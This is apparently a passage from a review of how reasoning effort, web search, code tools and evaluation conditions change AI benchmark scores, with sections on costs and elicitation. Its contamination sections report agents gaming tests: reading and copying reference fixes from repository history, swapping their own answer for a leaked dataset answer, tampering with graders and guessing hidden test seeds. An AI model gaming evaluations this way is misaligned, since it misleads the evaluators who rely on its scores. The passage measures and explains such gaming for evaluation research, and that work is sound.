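| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.6 | 20.7 | −5.9 | 29.7 | 25.5 | −4.2 |

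Scores rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the falls mainly to models relying too heavily on outside sources and failing to put together a coherent answer. They designed the questions to be solvable by reasoning alone, so few answers should have required looking up a fact. The rubrics reward sound judgment and clear working, which a model can neglect while it summarises web pages.

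All five models gained more from search in law than in finance. This fits the explanation that search helps by supplying missing facts, because legal questions more often depend on a particular statute or case. But the models are from 2025, and differences of a point or two may be noise because each score comes from a single run.

Search hurt numerical estimates more. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, or the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They compared four models with and without search, using up to 25 questions from each of four datasets on personality, health and jobs. Each model decided whether to search, and could do so up to five times per question.

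Estimates made with search were more accurate on only 39.8% of the questions, a result that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.009). Search increased the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, but had no significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6 with search, but this was on only 32 questions and could be due to chance.

Hobor and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and helps those with gaps in their knowledge. GPT-5.2 was the least accurate of the four models on the questions in this experiment. But in the main study, at the same low effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger median percentage error than GPT-5.2 (79.6% compared with 70.6%). This makes it hard to describe Sonnet as already accurate and GPT-5.2 as inaccurate.

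The choice of questions is another possible explanation. The researchers calculated the true answers from raw survey data and chose statistics that don't appear in the same form in published sources. A search couldn't return the exact figure, but it could easily return a similar one for a different age group, year or definition. A model that used that figure could end up further from the truth than its first guess. The models also ran at low effort, which may have left them little room to check whether a figure matched the question. Search did the least harm on job-market data and international health statistics, and the most on a detailed American health survey, where it improved only a quarter of the estimates. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it shows that search can lead a model to replace a reasonable estimate with a precise figure for a different question.

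### Code execution on its own

The effect of code execution is harder to determine because few of these experiments varied it separately. Sugiura and colleagues gave models web access and a terminal together. In the search experiments by Cole and colleagues, agents could run code whether or not they could search.

Akyürek and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They tested three models with search alone and then with both search and a tool for running code:

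| Model | Finance, search only | Finance, search and code | Law, search only | Law, search and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| o3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 33.3 | 32.5 | 37.4 | 37.7 |

Adding code execution changed the scores by less than one point in every case, as one would expect if arithmetic was seldom the obstacle. A lawyer deciding whether to settle a dispute needs little calculation, and even the finance questions mainly require advice that the model can write without running a program.

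The Japanese exams also suggest that code execution adds little on short calculations. Without tools, Fable 5 scored 100% on one bookkeeping exam and 98% on the other, so a calculator could hardly have improved its results. Weaker models made more mistakes on those exams, but they lost far more marks on tax law. Exact calculation probably helped on some questions, since models used it for taxes, depreciation and the present value of future payments. We can't tell from the exam scores how much it helped, because the same runs also had web access.

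The small effects found here may not hold for calculations on large spreadsheets, which neither set of questions tests. An exam question might involve a few dozen figures, while an accountant's ledger can hold thousands. A model working in text has to copy every figure correctly as well as add them up, whereas a program can read them directly from the file.

For some jobs, such as making GDPval's slide decks and workbooks, comparing scores with and without code execution makes little sense, because a model without it would be tested on a different job, such as describing a workbook in words. The same is true of OWE-Bench, where an agent has to run programs to find out whether a database is faster or a structural design passes its checks.

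## How much of a gain comes from looking up the answers?

A model with web access or a command line can raise its score without doing better work if it finds the answers to the test. Researchers publish many tests online, and people copy the questions and answers to study sites and forums. Some tasks come with files that still contain the solution. A model that works for longer has more chances to find the answer, so looking up answers can inflate the gains from both higher effort and tools.

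### Solutions left in the files

Each bug in SWE-Bench Pro comes from a software project whose programmers have already fixed it. In the original version of the benchmark, the project's stored history can include this reference fix, which an agent can find with a few commands and copy.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of their 44 sampled tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On tasks it solved at every setting, Sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. The extra calls alone are unlikely to explain the increase. If each call had the same small chance of turning up the fix, the share of tasks would have risen to only about 28%. Sol seems to have looked for the fix more actively at xhigh.

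The researchers then removed the history and blocked network access, except to approved sites for installing software packages. On the same 44 tasks, Sol's solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. With these restrictions, all eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower at their highest settings than they had without them.

The gains from higher reasoning effort shrank too. The table shows how many points each model gained between its lowest setting with reasoning on and its highest setting.

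| Model | Gain from effort, original version | Gain from effort, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 47.7 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.5 | −11.4 |

The average gain fell by about two-thirds, from 25.9 points to 8.2. The correction also affected comparisons between models. At xhigh, GPT-5.6 Luna beat the much more expensive Sol by 6.8 points in the original version but trailed it by 2.3 points, or one task, in the corrected version.

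Sol's 18.2-point fall at xhigh isn't the part of its gain that was false. The fall is larger than the whole 15.9-point gain, because the correction also lowered Sol's score at low effort by 2.3 points. A better estimate compares the gains in the two versions:

$$\text{false part} \approx \big[S_{\text{orig}}(\text{high}) - S_{\text{orig}}(\text{low})\big] - \big[S_{\text{corr}}(\text{high}) - S_{\text{corr}}(\text{low})\big]$$

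For Sol, this gives 15.9 − 0, or the entire gain. But even this estimate is rough, partly because it rests on single runs.

The correction may also have made the tasks harder in ways unrelated to copying. The network restrictions blocked ordinary documentation as well as published fixes. At xhigh, Sol still tried to find the answer online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks, and those failed attempts used up steps and money. The scoring rules count any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, so wasted searches could have caused some runs to fail. On the other hand, a model may have learned a published fix during training, and removing the history wouldn't prevent it from using that fix.

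Sol also didn't always need the fixes it read. It read the fix on 33 tasks, but lost only eight of its solved tasks when the fix was no longer available. These totals imply that on at least 15 tasks, Sol read the fix in the original version and also succeeded without it in the corrected one. In one run at xhigh, Sol worked on a repair, then found the official one in the history, overwrote its own file with it and confirmed that the two matched exactly. With reasoning off, it had solved the same task from the problem description and the code, at about a fifth of the cost.

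### Answers on the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied the same problem in agents that search the web. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity and logged the pages each one retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

Agents looked up the answer in a dataset for about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% of short factual questions from SimpleQA, and 1.9% to 4.2% of graduate-level science questions from GPQA. One agent compared its own wrong answer with the one in the dataset and submitted the dataset's.

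Agents usually did better on contaminated questions, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The effect on the full score depends on the share of contaminated questions, c, and on how much the leaked answer raises accuracy on them:

$$\text{inflation} = c \times (a_{\text{with answer}} - a_{\text{without answer}})$$

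If the 15% means percentage points, copies on Hugging Face added about half a point (0.034 × 15) to scores on Humanity's Last Exam. That can change the order of closely matched models, but it is much smaller than the gain from web search as a whole, which roughly tripled the score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, there.

Copies of the answers on other sites could have raised scores further. When Han and colleagues restricted search to pages published before each test came out, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, though they stayed well above the scores without search. Later pages include both copied answers and new material that a model could use legitimately, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of copying alone. The search tool also affects which answers a model can find. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because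 their tools couldn't read its dataset previews. But Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had retrieved answers from the answer key of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers on any site, using six sets of medical questions. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research with and without search, and had a language model check whether the pages the agent opened gave the answer. The last column combines their counts of questions where the agent found only the answer and questions where it also found other kinds of leak.

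| Test | Gain from search, in points | Questions on which the agent found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedQA | 2.3 | 2.7% |

Copying can raise a score by no more than the share of questions with leaked answers. On MedXpertQA, leaked answers could account for at most 0.9 of the 12.2 points gained, unless the checker missed many of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, they could account for at most two points. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' estimate that contamination inflated scores on that test by up to 4%.

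Copying leaked answers probably accounts for much less than the whole gain on MedMCQA, although there are enough leaked answers to account for all of it. The agent scored 72% without search and 87% with it. With search, it scored about 85% on the questions whose answers it didn't find. If those questions were as hard as the others, copying added only about two and a half points, because the agent could have answered most of the leaked questions anyway.

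A strong model can find many of a test's answers online and still score only slightly higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Audits that found little copying

Other evaluators have found far less copying. In JFinBench, the Japanese finance exams, only eight of 11,556 attempts lost their marks because a published answer had reached the model. Sugiura and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna audit the logs, and no agent in those eight attempts had searched for an answer key. Several agents had even excluded answer pages from their searches. Four of the eight were among DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 963 attempts, far too few to explain its 15.5-point gain from tools in that harness.

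In OWE-Bench's long engineering tasks, Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. This figure includes tampering with the grader and exploiting gaps in a task's checks, as well as looking up answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. All attempts to recover hidden answers failed, including GPT-6.1 Sol's attempt to guess the random seeds used to generate the test cases. Only eight trials with an exploit earned any marks, and setting those marks to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

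These rates depend on what the agents could find, what they had permission to do, and how hard they looked. OWE-Bench's tasks were new and had no published solutions, while in the original SWE-Bench Pro an agent could sometimes find the answer with a few commands. A model with a low rate on one test might therefore still look up answers on another.

### What each defence misses

A dated web snapshot is a stored copy of the web from before a test's release. OWE-Bench's snapshot kept agents from retrieving anything posted about the tasks later, and it gave every agent the same material to search, regardless of when the agent ran. But a snapshot doesn't help if the answers were already online before the test's release. MedQA's questions, for example, come from medical board exams, which study sites may have covered for years. A date filter on a live search engine is even less reliable, because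 it depends on each page having a correct date.

Blocking individual sites is easier, but it leaves copies of the answers on other sites. Tongyi Deep Research found one answer on Chegg, a study site that a ban on Hugging Face wouldn't cover. Owners can also restrict access to their datasets, but Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of these copies lacked the marker text that helps AI developers exclude test questions from training data. Allowing only approved sites, as Sun and colleagues did, blocks more of the copies but also blocks sources that a professional would normally use. Web filters also can't block access to a solution that is in the task's own files.

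New questions reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers in training or can find them online. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test of obscure facts less than 90 days old, taken from sources such as film databases and earthquake catalogues. But this protection is temporary. JFinBench's exams were only months old, and some answers were already online when the models took them. Evaluators who keep replacing questions also can't compare scores on the same test over time.

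Reading the logs can reveal copying by a route that nobody thought to block. This takes a lot of work, so evaluators usually have another model do it, and that model can miss cases. On Medbullets, the checker used by Wang and colleagues found 83% of the leaks that people had identified. In JFinBench, the checker, GPT-6 Luna, was given only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each tool output, so it could have missed an answer in the middle of a long page. Many commercial agents provide only a final report and a list of links, so outsiders have little to audit.

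Checking only page addresses is quicker but can mislead. Wang and colleagues flagged questions for which the search results included dataset hosts, exam sites or addresses containing a test's name. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. Those sites may have come up more often for hard questions. A suspicious address also doesn't mean the agent opened the page or found the answer there.

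Evaluators can't tell, even from a complete log, what the model would have done without the answer. To find out, they have to rerun the same questions with the source removed, as Sun et al. and Han et al. did.

### When looking it up is part of the job

Professionals look things up all the time, so a test that doesn't allow it wouldn't reflect how they work. But it is hard to decide which sources count as help and which give away the answers. One way to decide is to ask whether a similar source would exist for a new case.

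A statute passes this test, because an accountant can also consult it for the next client. A study site that lists the answer to a medical exam question fails, because it won't list the answer for a new patient. JFinBench's rules make the same distinction, allowing models to read the law but not the answer keys.

Looking up published research can be a legitimate way to answer a question, or it can defeat the purpose of the test. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues recorded a leakage rate of 78%. Such leakage is a serious flaw if the test is meant to measure reasoning from evidence, but a doctor with the same question would be right to find the article.

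Software is harder to judge. If someone else has already fixed a fault in a widely used program, a good engineer will usually find that fix, check that it suits the company's version and install it, since writing a new one would waste time and might introduce errors. In SWE-Bench Pro, however, the agent takes the fix from the project's later history, which doesn't exist yet when a programmer faces a new fault. A score that depends on that history is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would fix such a fault.

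An agent may also have to make this judgment itself. In the early JFinBench experiment where the inheritance-tax diagrams were missing, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash downloaded the official question paper from Japan's tax agency, reasoning that this was acceptable if it took only the diagrams and not the answer. A human candidate missing a page would also need a copy of the paper, but would normally ask the examiner for one.

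## What does the extra computation cost, and when does it pay?

Running an agent at high effort can cost several times as much as running it at low effort, sometimes with no better result. But on many professional tasks, an agent costs so little compared with a person's wages that a modest gain can justify a large increase in cost.

### Why the bill grows so fast

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, which include its reasoning. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's standard prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. OpenAI charges separate rates for text it has stored from earlier calls.

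An agent rereads its conversation at every call, so the amount it reads grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the request is s tokens long, the model writes a tokens per call, and everything stays in the conversation. Over n calls, the model writes na tokens and reads

$$ns + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

At GPT-6 Astra's standard prices, a tax memo with a 20,000-token request and ten calls, each writing 2,000 tokens, costs $3.90 ($2.90 for reading and $1.00 for writing). With twenty calls, it costs $9.80. If higher effort also doubles what the model writes in each call, the total is $15.60, four times the cost of the ten-call version. Discounts for stored text would lower all these totals.

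Sun and colleagues measured how much cost rose with effort on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not have improved the result. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were far smaller. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The cost of reading rose from $0.17 to $0.60 as the number of calls roughly doubled, and that of writing rose from about $0.10 to $0.64.

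Those figures come from the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, in which Sol often spent its extra calls searching for the published fix. The corrected version removes the fixes, but all eight models still cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much at their highest setting as at their lowest setting with reasoning on.

Sun and colleagues had to run the tasks to learn which ones low effort could solve. A customer can't know this in advance, so not all of this extra spending should be counted as waste.

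### Why switching reasoning off can cost more

With reasoning off, an agent can make several times as many calls, and each call adds the cost of rereading the conversation. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, its reading cost rose from $0.0021 per task at low effort to $0.0258 with reasoning off. This increase far outweighed the savings on reasoning tokens. Sun and colleagues found that Luna's total cost was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off.

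The amounts are tiny because Luna is cheap, but the same could happen with an expensive model. On DeepSWE's long software tasks, reading made up 69% to 91% of the cost at every effort level plotted. A setting that saves reasoning tokens but lengthens the conversation can therefore easily raise the total cost.

### Starting low and escalating

A cheaper approach is to try each task at the lowest effort, check the result, and retry at the highest effort only if the check fails. If a low-effort attempt costs c_L and succeeds with probability p, and a high-effort attempt costs c_H, the expected cost is

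$$c_L + (1-p)\,c_H$$

This is less than c_H when p is greater than c_L/c_H. With Sol's costs of $0.27 and $1.24, starting at low effort saves money if it succeeds more than 22% of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to cost more than average to retry.

Sun and colleagues calculated how this policy would have performed on their recorded runs. On Terminal-Bench, it would have raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% at max effort to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. All eight models would have solved more tasks than at their highest setting, but four would have cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost would have risen by 88%. Retrying some tasks at max can't cost more than running all of them at max, so DeepSeek's low-effort attempts must have cost at least 88% as much as its max-effort ones, which left little to save by starting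 low.

Some of the improvement in success comes from having a second attempt. To account for this, Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare three policies, each with one retry after a failure. "High" in the table means xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, whose two settings were high and max.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
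| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Two high-effort attempts solved the most tasks for every model, so escalation saves money but solves fewer tasks. For Sol, using high effort from the start raises the success rate by 3.1 percentage points and the cost by $2.25 per task, or about $73 for each extra task solved. For Luna, each extra task solved costs less than a dollar. A company that would pay an engineer for several hours of work on the same job might accept either price.

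All these results assume that the check catches every failure. Claude Sonnet 5 solved about 57% of Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort and 76% at xhigh, and escalation would have solved 83%. With an imperfect check, the agent would submit any failed work the check missed. If those misses were random, the check would need to catch nearly three-quarters of failures for escalation to beat xhigh.

Much professional work has no such check, and even in software, good results on the available tests may not be enough. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues found that one in seven software attempts passed every check on the cases the agent could see but scored zero on the hidden ones. When asked to forecast the hidden scores of their runs, models overestimated them by 21 points on average.

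Another model could check the work, but its reliability may depend on the error rate given in its instructions. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure. It caught every error when the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, but when they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up far fewer figures and missed nine of the 12. In a separate comparison, having a cheaper model write the briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone at high effort, and neither approach let an error through.

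Sun and colleagues had the model choose its effort level from the task description, which would make a check unnecessary. They found no consistent advantage over choosing levels at random.

### The best model depends on the budget

A customer with a fixed budget can also switch models instead of changing the effort level. In OWE-Bench, the best choice depends on how much the customer can spend. Cole and colleagues report these average costs per attempt at the full time limit:

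| Model | Score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | $105.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | $234.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | $75.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | $38.65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32.8% | $195.51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | $1.37 |

Among the six models that also ran at shorter time limits, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest on budgets below about $0.33 per attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol was best from there up to about $50, and Fable 5.2 was well ahead at $105. Despite its low price per token, DeepSeek wasn't the best value for longer work. Sol scored 14.7% with 1/32 of the time limit, slightly more than DeepSeek scored with the full limit, at about the same cost.

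Counting tokens instead of dollars favours GPT-6 Astra, but its tokens cost an average of $2.64 per million, compared with $0.50 for Fable 5.2. (Astra's average is below its standard price of $10 per million tokens for reading, so most of its tokens must have been stored text billed at a lower rate.) Astra cost four and a half times as much per attempt as Sol and scored three points higher, a gap that could be due to chance. A customer choosing between models needs to know the price, although token counts help researchers compare how much text models need.

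These costs exclude hardware. Seven of the tasks give the agent a graphics processor for the whole run, so a model that works for longer costs more than the table shows.

On the shorter tasks in GDPval, running a model can cost very little compared with the value of the work. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) ran five open models on the 220 public tasks. It valued a model's work at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage if an AI judge rated the work at least as good as the expert's, and at zero otherwise. GLM 5.2 cost $1.92 per task and produced $74.19 of value on this measure. Gemma 4 31B cost $0.86 and produced 44% less, so the extra $1.06 for GLM bought about $33 of value. Paying more didn't always help, since Qwen3.6-27B cost $4.12 and produced less than GLM.

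The judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, so these values are rough. They also leave out the cost of the time someone spends checking the work, which could be the largest expense.

### Time saved after an expert's review

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time GDPval's experts would save if they let a model try each task first. In their scenario, the expert reviews the model's work, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task from scratch. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert would take alone, and w the model's win rate, the average time per task is

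$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

The expert always spends R on review, and in a share 1 − w of cases also spends H redoing the task. On the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so

$$T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

With GPT-5, the expert saves 44 minutes and works 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 alone is about 90 times as fast as the expert, but reviewing and reworking its output uses up nearly all of that advantage.

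Under this formula, a model saves time only if its win rate, w, is greater than (M + R)/H, a threshold of about 28% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5% and its estimated speedup is 0.87, so an expert who tried it first would finish later than one who didn't.

The five points that GPT-5 gained from a better prompt and harness raise w from 0.39 to 0.44. In the formula, this reduces T to about 340 minutes and raises the speedup to 1.19, if the model's own time stays the same. That time would probably increase, because the new setup made four attempts at every task. The attempts would add little time if run in parallel, but one after another they would take about 18 minutes instead of 4.5, and the speedup would be only 1.14.

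The same reasoning shows how much extra computation is worth buying. If review costs the same either way, higher effort pays when

$$\Delta w \times H_C > \Delta M_C$$

where H_C is the cost of the expert's time, M_C is the model's bill, and Δ means the increase. An expert's work on a GDPval task costs $361 on average, so five more points are worth about $18. GPT-5's bill was about $0.76 per task. Higher effort that added five points would therefore pay even if it multiplied the bill by 20, but not if it multiplied it by 42.

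### What the estimate leaves out

Several of the formula's assumptions make the model look less useful than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that review should get faster with practice, and that an expert who sees what went wrong can improve the request before trying again. They also left out the time people spend reviewing human work, and the possibility that the human work is poor. Halving the review time, R, would save about 55 minutes per task, as much as adding 13 points to the win rate.

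The assumption about rework matters even more. Under the formula, the expert starts again whenever the human version would have been better, although graders thought many of GPT-5's losing submissions were good enough to use. Lijo's recalculated speedup ranges from 1.12, if every losing draft needs a complete redo, to 3.56, if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model could not exceed 3.56 without faster review, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking its work.

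Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated a speedup of 1.39 if the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough. This estimate favours the model because it assumes that each new attempt has the same 39% chance of success. In practice, GPT-5 may fail some tasks nearly every time, and the expert would waste hours reviewing those attempts.

The formula also assumes that the expert notices every bad submission, and it leaves out the harm a catastrophic mistake can do. Lijo suggests calculating a break-even time by dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task that get past review. If using GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task but lets through one more serious error per hundred tasks, the break-even time is 4,400 minutes, or about 73 hours. The saving is worthwhile only if such an error takes less time than that to fix, which is easily true of a misplaced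 logo but may not be true of a wrong diagnosis.

Recorded working times suggest that newer models save more time than was estimated for GPT-5. Zeinali and colleagues had records of experts doing the GDPval tasks without AI and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, weighted by the size of each occupation and sector, a speedup of about 1.3 times. The times with AI include writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. But different people worked with and without AI, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the time saved.

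## Does a low score reflect the model or the test conditions?

A model that fails a task in an evaluation may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, stopped too early, worked in an unsuitable harness or refused the request. Researchers have varied several of these conditions while keeping the model the same, and some changes raised its score by more than ten points.

### From cheap improvements to the elicitation gap

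Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, harnesses and methods of choosing among several answers. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training computation needed for the same result. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Some involved further training, so the figures cover more than getting better results from an unchanged model. Still, the figures suggest that a developer's tests of a new model could badly understate what other people would soon get out of it.

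METR's 2024 guidelines advise evaluators to check whether an easy, general fix would remove a failure before treating it as a limit of the model. Evaluators can rarely do this equally well for every model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that when METR estimated the length of tasks models could complete, it spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models and put less work into the rest. METR treats the resulting figures as reasonable lower bounds.

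A model's score can depend heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out its best performance. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. But readers of a published score often can't tell how much effort the tester made. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores for the benchmarks they were studying. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit, and 28 didn't report how many answers the model could submit.

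### The AI Security Institute's experiment

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much performance tests miss under the usual limits. They tested three generations from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken all six. They worked in the same harness on five benchmarks, at high or xhigh effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with oracle feedback and five without.

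The researchers also reused AISI's results from two hacking tests. One has 71 puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Ten models attempted the puzzles, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five attempted the network attack, with up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview attempted both. All attempts had oracle feedback.

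On the five main benchmarks, each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. The model could submit up to 999 answers within that budget. After each one, the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. If three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing, a separate model ended the attempt. With oracle feedback, the attempt also ended at the first fully correct answer.

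The models could run commands and programs on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. They had no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam, so a larger budget only let them think longer and answer again. Results on those two tests don't show what a model could do with a medical database or a search engine.

To plot scores against tokens, McFadyen and colleagues gave each attempt i a final credit sᵢ. The credit is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 if none was. On HealthBench, which allows partial credit, it is the highest score of any submission. If the model first earned that credit after κᵢ tokens, the attempt's score at a budget of t tokens is

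$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t \\ 0 & \text{if } \kappa_i > t \end{cases}$$

and the curve for a benchmark is the average of these scores over all attempts. The curve can never fall, because a model keeps its credit even if it later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

### What the usual budgets miss

The table shows the average gain in score from the usual published budget to the study's budget, combining results with and without feedback. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest one. The last column is a rough calculation of how fast scores rose over that range.

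| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Study's budget, tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
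| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures, which probably describe how much the gain varied between models. Either way, the two large gains are uncertain. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is about one and a half problems out of twelve, and some of the public problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

The gains also come from very different increases in budget. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while the one for Terminal-Bench grew by little more than a third. A fairer comparison divides each gain ΔS by the number of tenfold increases in the budget B:

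$$\text{gain per tenfold increase} = \frac{\Delta S}{\log_{10}(B_{\text{study}}/B_{\text{usual}})}$$

By this measure, Terminal-Bench scores were rising faster than those on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was only 1.3 points mostly because the limit was already generous and the researchers could add little to it. Their check at the end of each curve supports this, since all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. All ten models were also still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million, whereas every model on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual 16,000.

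Without feedback, the models used up their budget in 34% of attempts on Terminal-Bench. On the other four benchmarks, between 92% and 100% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens alone would probably not have prevented most failures on those four, at least in this harness, although the rule that stopped repetitive attempts may have cut off a few late recoveries.

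On HealthBench, the benchmark most relevant to professional work, models gained almost nothing from reasoning longer without new information. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, that the automated grader may have missed improvements, or that the harness may have been a poor fit for the test. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. If missing knowledge is the main cause, a search tool might raise scores where longer reasoning did not.

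### What newer models do with a large budget

Newer models scored higher at large budgets on nearly every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues split this progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks. Efficiency is how many tokens it writes to solve them.

The researchers estimated how each part changes with a model's release date. The table uses these estimates to show the difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

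| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Hacking puzzles | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six tests, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking puzzles, the gains in reach were mostly on the harder tasks. Newer models unlock harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so the researchers repeated the efficiency comparison using only tasks that every model had unlocked. The results were similar, though FrontierMath had too few such problems to check.

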